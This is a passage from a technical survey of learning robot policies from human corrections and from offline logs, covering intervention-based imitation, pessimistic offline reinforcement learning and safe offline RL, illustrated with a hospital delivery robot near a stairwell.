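In simpler driving simulations, real people supervised the learner, and unplanned delays occurred. Sometimes the supervisor didn't react in time, and sometimes they waited to see whether the car would recover by itself. Zhu and colleagues expect delays to grow as a policy improves, because people come to trust it. If they are right, the attention that HG-DAgger depends on is weakest when the remaining mistakes are rare and hard to anticipate.

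In their remedy, the supervisor rates how late each takeover was, from 1 for a minor mistake to 4 for a crash or a takeover that couldn't prevent one. A cost function is then trained on comparisons between stretches of driving. If the supervisor was at least as tolerant during a stretch that led to a takeover as during one that didn't, the stretch that led to the takeover must have the higher cost. The new policy imitates the expert's corrections and avoids high-cost actions everywhere else.

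| Task | HG-DAgger: crashed or left the road | With delays modeled |
|---|---|---|
| Highway | 85% | 34% |
| Roundabout | 36% | 24% |
| Intersection | 45% | 40% |

The failures here also include driving on the wrong side of the road. On the highway, the improved policy covered 928 units of distance instead of 510, at a slightly lower speed. It learned from more than 2,200 interventions there, the most in any of the experiments. With less careful ratings, the failure rate was 58%.

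An earlier method, EIL, treats the states just before a takeover as bad and the rest as good. On the highway, its policy failed in every run. The method would make sense if the supervisor always took over immediately, but when the supervisor is slow, it counts some driving that is already heading for a crash as good.

### Seeing the mistake before it happens

The operator can react earlier if the robot shows its plans. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, built a system called PHIL that draws a robot arm's next 1.5 seconds of movement over the real scene in the operator's headset. The operator takes over if the path looks wrong. Meanwhile, the policy keeps planning, and the system pairs each plan the operator rejects with the movement the operator made instead from the same position. Training then teaches the policy to prefer the operator's movement.

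On four real tasks, including folding a towel and putting a carrot in a pot, PHIL succeeded in 70.3% of trials, while HG-DAgger succeeded in 44.0%. This comparison changes both the way people give corrections and the way the policy learns from them. Jiang and colleagues also varied the two separately, using the smallest sets of demonstrations. Averaged over the four tasks, their success rates were:

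| How the policy learns | Corrections from watching the robot | Corrections from the preview | Some of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the corrections | 37% | 40% | 52% |
| Prefers corrections to rejected plans | 31% | 54% | 12% |

Each average covers 100 trials, so differences of a few points mean little. The preview alone made hardly any difference, and the new training method alone didn't help, but combining them did. But in the last column, where two of the five correction episodes came from the preview and three from ordinary watching, plain copying did almost as well as the full system, while PHIL's own training method did very badly.

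Policies trained on ordinary corrections also often performed recovery movements when nothing had gone wrong. Policies trained with the preview did this about a tenth as often. Avoiding unnecessary recoveries makes the robot more efficient, but early corrections also contain fewer examples of recovery, which the robot may need if someone bumps into it. Copying a mixture worked well, which suggests that both kinds of correction are useful.

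The same study tested X-VLA, a large robot policy that takes camera images and written instructions as input and was pretrained on data from other robots. Before any corrections, it put a lemon in a drawer and closed the drawer in only 1 of 75 trials, across three amounts of demonstration data. After five episodes of ordinary corrections for each amount, it succeeded in 51 of 75 trials, and with PHIL in 71 of 75. In towel folding, ordinary corrections raised successes only from 32 to 34, while PHIL raised them to 52. Pretraining on large amounts of data evidently doesn't remove the need for corrections on a new task, but a few corrections can greatly improve the success rate.

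### Sharing the controls

When a person takes over from the policy completely, the robot can jolt, and the person may steer it into situations that are new to the policy. *BlenDAgger* (Smith, Sun and colleagues, 2026) instead has the robot carry out a weighted average of the person's command and the policy's during an intervention. The person's share increases when the two commands differ, when the scene is unfamiliar to the policy, or when the person pushes the controls harder. On average, the person and the policy each had about half the control.

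Two of the researchers gave corrections over five rounds, with 15 runs per round on each real task. The policy trained on blended corrections then put a can away in a cupboard in 70% of tests, compared with 40% for HG-DAgger. It scooped almonds into a bag without spilling in 50% of tests, compared with 15%. Each figure comes from only 20 tests, but blending did better in every round on both tasks. Blending also made the changes of control 57% smoother. On a simple simulated task, both methods leveled off at about 90%.

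The results were weaker when 14 people with little experience of robot arms gave the corrections, though blending still did better in three of four comparisons. In almond scooping, the novices' corrections under HG-DAgger reduced the policy's success to zero, so bad corrections can be worse than none. Whoever supervises the delivery robot will therefore need some training.

Blending also means that the robot doesn't fully obey a person who intervenes. In a simulated coffee-making task, Smith and colleagues measured how long the robot's movement took to roughly match the person's command. The median was 0.15 seconds for HG-DAgger, 0.20 seconds for their adjustable blend, and 1.15 seconds for a fixed half-and-half mixture. The policies trained with the fixed mixture did better than those trained with HG-DAgger, so a designer who looked only at final success might accept the delay, even though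 the robot beside the stairwell would travel more than a meter in that time.

### Runs without corrections

In most supervised runs, the robot is in control most of the time. Training it to copy its uncorrected actions can lower its success, even though nobody objected to them. *Old Experience, New Lessons* (Li, Della Santina and Kober, 2026) tested this on five simulated tasks, each with two ways of collecting data. Copying the robot's old actions along with the corrections lowered success in nine of the ten comparisons. Including only the old actions from successful runs still lowered it in eight.

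The SeRA method keeps the old states but replaces the actions. Later policies, which have learned from more corrections, propose an action for each old state. SeRA uses a proposal only if the later policies agree with each other. It then accepts any action at least as close to the proposal as the old action was, rather than requiring an exact match.

On a real robot that picked two tomatoes and placed them in a bowl, SeRA succeeded in 16 of 20 trials, while a policy trained only on fully corrected sequences succeeded in 8. Every method used the same human feedback, including 5,700 correction samples, and 14 hours of training. Half of the improvement came from also using sequences that the person had only partly corrected, which raised successes to 12 without any new labels for old runs.

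Without the check for agreement, success on a simulated assembly task fell from 98.9% to 9.5%, far below the result of ignoring the uncorrected runs. But policies that learn from the same corrections can agree on the same mistake. Suppose the delivery robot once passed the stairwell in the right lane and completed its delivery while the porter wasn't looking. If the porter never corrects the robot in that lane, the later policies may all propose going straight on, and SeRA would accept the proposal.

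## How does reinforcement learning from logs avoid trusting untried actions?

SeRA could accept the run through the right lane because its only evidence about that run was that nobody had corrected it. A log with rewards contains more information. Suppose the hospital's log mixes runs by the careful porter with runs by an abandoned prototype that wandered between lanes and often stopped. A clone imitates both, in proportion to how often each drove. Offline reinforcement learning can use the rewards to identify which actions led to completed deliveries, no matter which of the two took them.

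In *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) compared cloning with their reward-based method on D4RL, a standard collection of logs from simulated robots. Scores run from about 0 for random actions to about 100 for an expert. On a log that mixed random and expert runs of Hopper, a one-legged jumping robot, cloning scored 10.1 and their method scored 110.5. On a log of only expert runs, cloning scored 109.0 and their method scored 109.9. Learning from rewards therefore helps most when the log mixes good and bad runs.

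### Learning one value from the next

The definition of recoverability used a **Q-function** in which the expert took over after the first action. Here, Q(s, a) estimates the total future reward if the learner takes action a in state s and then continues with the best actions it can find. Most methods also apply a discount factor γ, such as 0.99, so a reward t steps ahead counts γ^t times as much as an immediate one.

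A log rarely contains enough complete runs to average the results of every action in every state. Q-learning gets around this with the Bellman update, which needs only single transitions. If action a led from state s to state s′ and earned reward r, the update moves Q(s, a) toward

r + γ × max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over all actions a′ available in s′. Repeated updates carry information backward from the end of a run, one step at a time. This is how a policy can combine the best parts of different runs.

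The trouble comes from the maximum, which includes actions that nobody took. Suppose the log shows the robot going straight from meter 44 to meter 45 in the middle lane, and every driver who reached that point then went straight or veered left. The maximum also includes the estimate for veering right, which is whatever number the network produces. If that number is too high, the update uses it and carries the error into the value of going straight at meter 44.

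### How a small error becomes a large one

Suppose a state has ten untried actions, each with a true value of 0, and the estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the largest of the ten is too high by 1.54 on average. If the same thing happens at every update, the overestimate m of the best-looking action settles where

m = 1.54 + 0.99m,

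which gives m ≈ 154. For comparison, a robot that earned 1 per step forever would have a discounted total of 100. A worthless action can thus look better than perfect driving.

The errors of a real network aren't independent, so 154 is only an illustration. An agent that can still act will correct an overrated action by trying it, getting no reward and lowering the estimate, but an agent that learns from a fixed log never gets that correction.

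Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) call this problem extrapolation error in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*. They trained DDPG, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, on logs from the Hopper task of about a million steps each. One log came from an agent whose actions included a lot of random noise, and another came from a trained expert. The offline agent did much worse on both than the agent that had produced the log, and its value estimates were unstable or grew without limit. When trained on the expert's log, it soon learned to take actions the expert never took, because it estimated their values to be higher.

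In another test, two agents used the same algorithm and learned from the same growing dataset, but only one acted. The agent that only watched did much worse in every trial. The dataset contained the results of the acting agent's mistakes, which could correct that agent's overestimates but not the other's.

### Staying near the behavior policy

One remedy is to keep the learned policy close to the actions in the log. Fujimoto and colleagues' BCQ (Batch-Constrained deep Q-learning) trains a generative model to propose several actions like those logged in similar states. A second network can adjust each proposal slightly, and BCQ chooses the one with the highest Q-value. The Bellman update uses the same restricted choice, so an overestimate for an untried action, such as veering right, can't inflate other estimates. BCQ also trains two Q-functions and uses the lower of their estimates, which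 reduces the estimated value of unfamiliar states.

For problems with finitely many states and no randomness, Fujimoto and colleagues prove that this kind of constrained Q-learning does at least as well as the behavior policy from any state in the log. The guarantee wouldn't cover the stairwell, where the same action may or may not tip the robot over. If the log contains three runs in which a wheel hung over the edge, and the robot happened to stay upright in all of them, the action looks harmless.

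*Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) repeated the comparison on Atari games, using logs that each came from a single policy. Existing algorithms did worse than the policy that produced the log, and a version of BCQ for discrete actions beat all of those algorithms.

Fujimoto and Gu proposed a simpler constraint in 2021, called TD3+BC, which adds a cloning term to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. For each logged state s and action a, the policy π maximizes

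λQ(s, π(s)) − |π(s) − a|²,

where λ sets the weight on value. Waymo's combination of imitation and reinforcement learning works on a similar principle, though that policy could also practice in a simulator.

These constraints differ in how they treat a rare good action. If 95% of the logged actions in some state came from the prototype, TD3+BC's cloning term mostly pulls the policy toward the prototype's driving. BCQ can freely choose the porter's action if its generative model proposes it. BCQ therefore depends on an accurate model of the behavior policy, which Kumar and colleagues expect to be hard to learn when a log has several sources.

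### Learning only from actions in the log

Implicit Q-learning never looks up the value of an untried action. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021) replaces the maximum in the Bellman update with V(s′), an estimate of how well the better logged actions do in the next state.

The method fits V with a lopsided squared error. If u is the gap Q(s, a) − V(s) for a logged action, the loss is τu² when u is positive and (1 − τ)u² when it is negative. The fitted V is called an expectile. *HOFLON* (2025), a paper on controlling industrial processes, explains that τ = 0.5 makes V the average value of the logged actions, and that raising τ toward 1 moves V toward the value of the best action the data supports.

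Suppose that in one state, nine of ten logged actions were worth 0 and the tenth was worth 10. Then V is 1 when τ = 0.5, about 2.1 when τ = 0.7, 5 when τ = 0.9, and about 9.2 when τ = 0.99. *From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026), which builds on this loss, describes 0.7 as the typical setting, so a rare good action usually gets little weight. Raising τ gives that action more weight, but also gives more weight to estimates that are too high by chance. In tests reported in *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023), setting τ too high cut the method's total score by 16.2%. Four other implementation choices each cut it by 14.4% to 17.2%.

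The Q-function still uses ordinary squared error, with r + γV(s′) as its target. This averages over an action's chance outcomes, so putting a wheel over the edge doesn't get a high value just because one robot did it without falling when others fell.

The final policy copies logged actions, weighting each by exp(β(Q(s, a) − V(s))). With β = 0, this is plain cloning. With β = 1, an action worth 2 more than V gets about seven times the weight of an action worth V. *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) gives TD3+BC's objective as an alternative for this last step. In either case, the value estimates come only from actions that drivers took. If a good maneuver never appears in the log, the method has no evidence that it is good.

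### Lowering the values themselves

A third approach leaves the policy free but makes poorly supported actions look worse. This is **pessimism**, or conservatism: lowering value estimates where the data is thin, so that the policy avoids what it can't judge. Kumar and colleagues' conservative Q-learning (CQL) trains the Q-function to minimize

α × (average Q of the policy's actions − average Q of the logged actions) + ½ × average of (Q − Bellman target)².

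Both averages in the first part are over states in the log. The second part is the ordinary Q-learning error, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The change takes about 20 lines of code.

For a single state with a separate estimate for each action, setting the derivative to zero shows that the penalty lowers each action's value by

α × (π/f − 1),

where π is the policy's probability of taking the action and f is the action's share of the log in that state. Suppose α = 1 and the robot is in the middle lane before the stairwell. The policy would veer right with probability 0.8, but drivers did so only 10% of the time. The penalty lowers the value of veering right by 0.8/0.1 − 1 = 7. The other logged action is veering left, with a policy probability of 0.2 and a log share of 0.9, and its value rises by about 0.78. The policy's average value falls by 0.8 × 7 − 0.2 × 0.78, or about 5.4.

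If the policy went back to the drivers' proportions, both changes would disappear. Any departure from those proportions lowers the policy's average by α times the sum of (π − f)²/f over the actions. A simpler version of the method leaves out the average over logged actions. In this example, it would lower the two values by 8 and 0.22, and the policy's average by 6.4, so including that average removes some unnecessary caution.

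### What the lower bound guarantees

Let V(s) be the true value of following the policy from state s, and V̂(s) the value that CQL estimates. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

V̂(s) ≤ V(s) − α × P(s) + E(s)

for every state in the log. P(s) adds up the average drops, like the 5.4 above but for α = 1, over the states the policy would go on to visit, with later ones discounted. E(s) does the same for the sampling errors, and each state's contribution shrinks with the square root of the number of times the log visits it. If α is large enough for the penalty to outweigh the sampling error, the estimate can't exceed the true value.

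The theorem assumes a separate table entry for every state and action, and a log that contains every action at least once in every state it visits. The researchers also prove versions for linear functions and certain neural networks. The simplest version of the guarantee doesn't cover the untried veer to the right at meter 45, because that action's share of zero would make the formula above divide by zero.

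The bound also applies to the policy's average value, not to the value of each action. In the example, the estimate for veering left rose by 0.78 and could now be too high. The α needed for the bound to hold also grows without limit as the policy approaches the drivers' behavior, because the penalty shrinks to zero while the sampling error remains.

Another theorem shows that, with high probability, the learned policy's true performance falls below the behavior policy's by at most a certain margin. This margin grows where the log has little data and shrinks if the learned policy appears much better on the logged data. In experiments on three tasks, CQL's value estimates were below the rewards its policies earned, while the methods it was compared with tended to overestimate.

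None of this covers states missing from the log. As Kumar and colleagues point out, training never uses value estimates for such states, but the finished policy may still reach one.

### Counting how often the log tried something

CQL's penalty depends on an action's share of the log, so for a given α, an action taken in one run out of ten gets the same penalty as one taken in a million out of ten million. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, use a penalty that reflects how uncertain the estimate is. Their method, pessimistic value iteration, subtracts the bonus that agents often add to the value of unfamiliar actions to encourage exploration.

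The method starts at the last step of the run and works backward. For each state and action, it computes

average logged reward + average estimated value of the next state − penalty.

In the version for lookup tables given by *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021), the penalty is

C × H × log(HSA/δ) / √n,

where C is a constant, H is the horizon, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and n is how often the log contains that action in that state at that step. An action that never occurs gets the same penalty as one that occurs once.

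Suppose a robot has to choose between two elevators, and the penalty is simply 1/√n, where n is the number of logged trips in that elevator. The log contains 10,000 trips in the old elevator, 60% of them on time, and one trip in the new elevator, which was on time. The raw averages are 0.6 and 1, so a naive learner picks the new elevator. A learner that subtracts the penalty gets 0.59 and 0, so it picks the old one.

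Jin and colleagues call the naive learner's mistake spurious correlation, where an irrelevant path that rarely appears in the log looks good by luck. They separate it from intrinsic uncertainty, which is what can't be learned from the log about the best policy's own path. If the new elevator is better, one trip isn't enough to establish that, and no method can fix this without more data.

The proof follows this separation. The policy's shortfall equals the estimation error along the best policy's path minus the error along the learned policy's path, plus a term that isn't positive if the learner always picks the highest estimate. Here, error means how far an estimate lies below its correct target. When the penalty is large enough, this error is never negative, so the learned policy's path can't add to the shortfall. It is also at most twice the penalty, which gives

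shortfall ≤ 2 × (expected total penalty along the best policy's path).

The bound shows what matters, but the simple penalty is far too large for practical use. In the 100-meter corridor, with 300 states, 4 actions and 95% confidence, guaranteeing a loss of at most one meter of progress would take about 86 billion visits to each state on the path, even with C = 1.

### What the log has to cover

This bound involves only the best policy's path. **Coverage** measures how well the data contains the states and actions that a policy would use. A common measure is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of a pair's frequency under the policy to its frequency in the log. If at least 2% of logged runs come from the careful porter, the ratio for the porter's policy is at most 50, however badly the prototype drove in the rest. If the log lacks a state that the policy would visit, the ratio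 is infinite. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, notes that reliable improvement is then impossible without further assumptions.

Many earlier theorems required the ratio to be finite for every policy. In the corridor, some policies drive straight over the edge, so the log would have to include such runs. With pessimism, a log that covers one good policy can be enough, which makes it possible to learn from careful drivers.

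That relaxation applies fully to lookup tables. When values depend on features of the state, such as distances and speeds, coverage has to be combined with assumptions about what the learner can represent. *A Tutorial* (Che, 2025) sets out which combinations work. Covering a single policy is enough if rewards and transitions are both linear in known features. Supervised learning would normally succeed if the learner could represent every policy's value and the log varied in every feature. Under those same conditions, offline reinforcement learning needs on the order of (d/2)^H examples in the worst case, where d is the number of features and H is the number of steps. For 10 features and 20 steps, that is about 95 trillion examples. Errors can multiply because each estimate serves as the target for the step before it.

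### Benchmark results in 2020 and now

Kumar and colleagues' results helped make pessimism the standard approach. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) lists more recent scores on the same simulated robots, and the table compares the two sets of results. "Medium" logs come from a partly trained policy, and "replay" logs contain what such a policy did while it was learning. SAC is a standard online algorithm, applied here to the log without any safeguard. VIPO is the pessimistic method with the highest average in the newer comparison.

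| Log | SAC, 2020 | Cloning, 2020 | CQL, 2020 | CQL, newer data | VIPO | NEUBAY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, random | 4.1 | 1.6 | 7.0 | 5.4 | 20.0 | 34.1 |
| Hopper, medium | 0.8 | 29.0 | 58.0 | 61.9 | 107.7 | 54.2 |
| Hopper, replay | 3.5 | 11.8 | 48.6 | 86.3 | 109.6 | 110.6 |
| HalfCheetah, medium and expert | 1.8 | 35.8 | 62.4 | 95.0 | 110.0 | 109.5 |
| Average of 12 logs | 4.3 | 25.5 | 52.4 | 61.6 | 83.6 | 80.1 |

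D4RL's maintainers released new versions of the logs between the two comparisons, so the difference between the two CQL columns doesn't measure progress. The 2020 paper gives identical comparison scores for two Walker2d logs, probably because of a copying error. The duplication slightly affects the SAC and cloning averages, but not the conclusion that an unprotected algorithm fails on most logs.

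Newer methods clearly do better than CQL. But Ni and colleagues, as is usual, choose some settings for each log by running the resulting policies in the environment itself, which in their case is a simulator. For the delivery robot, that would mean testing candidate policies beside the stairwell. Choosing between them without such tests is a separate problem.

### When caution costs too much

Repeated updates compound penalties just as they compound errors. If every state on a path carried the 5.4 penalty from the earlier example, the discounted total would be about 540, more than five times the value of perfect driving. A policy trained with such penalties will mostly choose actions found in the log, even when the log is poor.

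Ni and colleagues give the example of a choice between two slot machines. The log contains only plays of the first, which pays out half the time. They trained a set of models on this log, and the models' predictions disagreed about ten times as much for the second machine as for the first. With a large enough penalty for disagreement, the agent always plays the first machine, even if the second would pay every time. An agent without the penalty tries the second machine during use, remembers the results and settles on the better machine, so it loses only a little if the second is worse and gains a lot if it is better.

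### Uneven pessimism

According to *Generalization in offline RL* (Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer, 2026), the structure of pessimism matters more than its amount when a policy has to work somewhere new. Suppose the hospital has identical corridors on four floors, but drivers happened to use the middle lane only on the second. A penalty for actions with little data lowers the estimated value of the middle lane on the other three floors. A network trained on these values learns to treat the floor number as relevant, and it may make the same mistake on a fifth floor.

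Weltevrede and colleagues prove that even unlimited pessimism needn't harm performance in new settings if the lowered values preserve the task's symmetries and the best action's value stays far enough above the others. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network. They also prove that mild pessimism that breaks the symmetry can do worse than extreme pessimism that preserves it.

The experiment used a simulated two-jointed arm that had to reach the center of a circle. The arm's base stood at one of four evenly spaced points on the circle during training, and could be anywhere on the circle during testing. A perfect score is about 1.

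| Largest gap between true and lowered value | Even pessimism: training | Even: test | Uneven pessimism: training | Uneven: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.23 |

The middle row is the clearest evidence because both versions mastered the training positions but only the uneven one failed elsewhere. In the last row, the uneven version had already failed in training.

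In these tests, the researchers supplied the lowered values themselves. In real offline learning, the log determines where values are lowered, so they added a loss that makes the policy give the same output for rotated versions of a scene. On a log of mixed quality from a single base position, this raised implicit Q-learning's test score from 0.34 to 0.96, while adding rotated examples to the training data raised it to only 0.68. This method requires knowing the symmetry in advance, and they tested it on only one simulated arm. It could also be dangerous where the symmetry is false, for example if only one floor had an open stairwell.

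### Replacing the penalty with many possible worlds

NEUBAY, Ni and colleagues' method, removes the explicit penalty. It trains 100 models of the environment on the log, treats each as a possible version of the real environment, and searches for a policy that does well on average across them. Each simulated run uses a single model, and the policy takes the run so far as input, so it can learn to infer which model it is in.

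Without a penalty, overestimation becomes a danger again. NEUBAY limits it with long imagined runs. The target for each update combines H imagined rewards, rather than one, with γ^H times the estimate of everything after them. With γ = 0.99, the estimate's weight is 0.99 after one step but 0.37 after 100. If the error of 1.54 entered only once every 100 steps, it would build up to about 2.4 instead of 154.

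This only moves the problem to the models, whose errors grow over a long run. NEUBAY therefore ends an imagined run when the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the log. A quarter of the runs typically lasted at least 64 to 512 steps, depending on the task. A stricter cutoff, which kept the runs shorter, lowered the average score on the 12 logs in the table from 80.1 to 22.5, mostly because of overestimation.

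NEUBAY beat the best previous results on 7 of 33 logs, 3 of them by a statistically significant margin. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality logs and on 5 of 7 medium-quality logs with moderate coverage.

### What a defender of pessimism can reply

The same experiments also provide some evidence for pessimism. NEUBAY was among the best methods on only 3 of the 15 medium-quality logs with narrow coverage. On AntMaze, where a four-legged robot must navigate a maze, it averaged 28.8, compared with 64.9 for the best pessimistic method that also learns a model. Adding a penalty to NEUBAY raised its score on the medium Hopper log from 54.2 to 105.8. Recordings of one careful porter also have narrow coverage, so these cases are closer to the corridor example than the ones where NEUBAY does best.

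But adding the penalty didn't help everywhere. A small penalty made almost no difference on average across the 12 logs in the table, and on the AntMaze tasks that NEUBAY could partly solve, even the smallest penalty lowered its score from 43.2 to 5.0. The defender can also argue that NEUBAY has its own form of caution, since it stops relying on its models where they disagree too much.

A stronger reply is that trying the unknown slot machine costs at most one payout, while trying an unknown lane beside a stairwell can destroy the robot. A policy that remembers its mistakes can't benefit from remembering that one. An objective that averages over possible worlds accepts a small chance of disaster if the likely gain is large enough, unless the reward penalizes disaster heavily.

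Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, accept that conservative training fits high-stakes uses and that some conservatism may still be necessary. They argue against too much of it for policies that will keep learning after deployment. If offline training reduces an action's probability to almost zero, the policy may never try it again, even if later experience would have shown it to be good. A hospital could address both points by letting the robot try new routes in an empty lobby but not beside the stairs.

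Pessimism also penalizes actions with little data, which aren't necessarily the dangerous ones. If the prototype drove along the edge of the stairwell thousands of times and usually arrived early, the log covers that route well, and no penalty for unfamiliarity will rule it out. A pessimistic policy may stay close to well-logged behavior even when the rewards are wrong, an effect called the survival instinct, but this doesn't help if that behavior is itself unsafe. To rule out the route along the edge, the learner needs a separate safety constraint.

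## How can safety limits be learned from logs?

On some logs, pessimism comes close to keeping a policy safe without a separate constraint. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained agents on standard logs after replacing the recorded rewards with zeros, random values between 0 and 1, or the true rewards with their signs reversed. The table shows how ATAC, a pessimistic algorithm, scored on simulated robots from D4RL.

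| Log | Runs in the log | Cloning | True reward | All zero | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Walker2d, medium | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Hopper, replay | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| HalfCheetah, medium and expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

On the medium Hopper log, the agents trained with the three wrong rewards all got better results than the agent trained with the true reward. They also stayed upright longer, each averaging at least 997 of a run's 1,000 steps, compared with 808 for the agent trained with the true reward and 457 for the runs in the log.

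### Why wrong rewards can work

A pessimistic learner treats whatever the log doesn't show as the worst case. Suppose the porter pressed an emergency stop whenever the robot came close to the edge of the stairwell, and each of those recordings ends there. The learner has no data on what follows those moments, so it gives them a very low value, even if every reward in the log is zero. The runs along the left wall continue to the far end of the corridor and keep their value of zero, so the policy stays left. Li and colleagues call this tendency the survival instinct.

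A sufficiently pessimistic algorithm provably finds an approximate solution to the problem of maximizing the given reward, even if that reward is wrong, while staying within the logged states and actions. If the log contains only safe states, and some safe policy can stay among them, the learned policy is safe with high probability.

Whether the policy also performs well depends on how people collected the data. Hopper and Walker2d runs end when the robot falls, so the longest runs tend to be the best, and an agent that avoids running out of data also walks well. HalfCheetah runs always last 1,000 steps, and agents trained there with the wrong rewards did worse than cloning. The Hopper replay log contains more varied behavior, so an agent has more ways to stay within it without moving forward quickly. The abandoned prototype's long stops would have a similar effect in the corridor. With reversed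 rewards, the robot could learn to stand still, which is safe and well represented in the log.

The result also depends on the algorithm. On the medium Walker2d log, conservative Q-learning scored 81.4 with the true reward and between 1.2 and 14.5 with the wrong ones.

Although the rewards used in training were wrong, the experiments also relied on knowing what counted as a fall and as good walking. Before training, Li and colleagues deleted the moments when Hopper and Walker2d fell from the logs, because otherwise an agent could fall and still stay within the logged behavior. They also chose the degree of pessimism for each log by running the policies and checking their true scores.

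They then tried the same idea on 16 navigation tasks from DSRL, a benchmark of logs that record a cost and a reward at every step. They deleted every step with a nonzero cost and ran ATAC on the rest. ATAC stayed within the benchmark's cost limit on 9 tasks. The best specialized method for each task, which had the full log with its costs, did so on 7. But on the four tasks that involve driving in a circle without crossing a boundary, ATAC's cost was 2.8 to 6 times the limit, while the specialized methods' cost was at most 2.5 times the limit.

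Pessimism can therefore provide a good deal of safety if someone first removes the unsafe steps. This requires a record of which steps were unsafe, which a learner can also use directly.

### A limit on average cost

Most methods that use recorded costs address the problem that Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025), in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write as

maximize E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ κ,

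where R and C are a run's total reward and total cost, E is the average over runs, and κ is the limit. A common approach puts a price λ on cost and trains the policy on reward minus λ times cost. If the policy's estimated cost is over the limit, the learner raises the price, and if there is room to spare, it lowers the price.

Suppose a careful policy stops ten times for trolleys in the corridor, earns a reward of 90 and never puts a wheel over the edge. A fast policy passes the trolleys on the right, earns 100 and has an expected cost of 0.05 per run. The fast policy scores higher until the penalty per unit of cost reaches 200, above which the careful policy does. A learner that keeps adjusting the penalty can therefore swing back and forth between the two. Chemingui and colleagues report that such methods often oscillate or settle on policies that earn almost no reward. Their method repeatedly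 picks from a short list of fixed penalties and trains the policy a little further after each pick. A list of two penalties was enough for state-of-the-art results on DSRL.

The example also shows that a limit on average cost can allow dangerous runs. With κ = 0.01, the best solution is to drive dangerously fast past the stairwell on 20% of runs and carefully on the others. This earns 92 on average and has an expected cost of exactly 0.01.

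Adding up costs can even rank a worse outcome as better. Because a fall ends the run, a robot that falls immediately gets a total cost of only 1, while one that stays at the edge for 20 steps without falling gets 20. The hospital could add a large extra cost for a fall, but the learner would still weight it by the estimated probability of a fall, and a log contains few falls to estimate it from.

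### Estimating the cost, or asking for a low one

CPQ, or constraints-penalized Q-learning, trains a second Q-function to estimate future cost instead of reward. It adapts conservative Q-learning to safety by raising the estimated cost of actions with little support in the data. When it improves the policy, it excludes actions whose estimated cost is too high.

*Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) compared CPQ with several other methods on 17 DSRL tasks. CPQ stayed within the cost limit on all nine driving tasks, but its reward was slightly below zero on the benchmark's scale, so it was of little practical use. On a task where a ball has to roll quickly down a corridor without exceeding a speed limit, its cost was almost 14 times the limit. Raising cost estimates, as CPQ does, evidently doesn't ensure that a policy is cautious where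 it needs to be.

The constrained decision transformer (CDT) learns to predict each logged action from the recent part of the run and the total reward and total cost collected over the rest of it. In use, an operator sets a high reward and a low cost as targets, and the model produces the actions that would usually go with them. The operator can change the targets without retraining. But setting a low target doesn't guarantee a low cost, and CDT stayed within the limit on only 6 of the 17 tasks. The log may contain no runs that combine the two targets, and some of its low-cost runs may have involved reckless actions that avoided a higher cost only by luck.

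### States that are already lost

A learner can try to avoid every state from which a violation is inevitable, instead of limiting a total. A state is **viable** if some course of action from it avoids every future violation. A state can be safe at the moment but not viable, as when a car is one meter from a wall and heading toward it at full speed.

Suppose the robot is carrying a load so heavy that it can't stop between meters 40 and 44. It can still go straight or veer. A spill covers the middle and right lanes at meters 42 and 43. A robot on the spill slides one lane to the right with each meter it moves forward, whatever it does. The stairwell is just beyond the right lane.

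An algorithm can find the viable states by starting with a list of every position on the floor and shortening it in rounds. Each round removes any position from which no action leads to a position still on the list.

| Lane | Meter 40 | Meter 41 | Meter 42 | Meter 43 | Meter 44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | viable | viable | viable | viable | viable |
| Middle | viable | viable | removed in round 2 | viable | viable |
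| Right | viable | removed in round 3 | removed in round 1 | removed in round 1 | viable |

Round 1 removes the two positions on the spill in the right lane, because the robot's next slide takes it over the edge. Round 2 removes the middle lane at meter 42, because it leads only to the right lane at meter 43. Round 3 removes the right lane at meter 41. The floor there is dry and the robot can still steer, but going straight or veering left leads to a position already removed, and veering right leads over the edge. Round 4 removes nothing, so the remaining positions are the viable ones. From the right lane at meter 40, the robot can still avoid going over the edge by veering left twice.

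In symbols, K₀ is the set of states without a violation, and

K_(k+1) = K_k ∩ Pre(K_k),

where Pre(K) contains every state with some action that leads into K with probability 1. A state in K_k can avoid violations for at least k more steps. This calculation needs a map of where each action leads, and a learner with only a log doesn't have one.

### Estimating the worst that lies ahead

FISOR, the method in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model* (2024), estimates which states are viable from logged transitions. In states it classifies as viable, it trains the policy to seek high reward while staying among viable states, and in other states, to minimize violations. Because each state has only one objective, FISOR doesn't need the weight λ.

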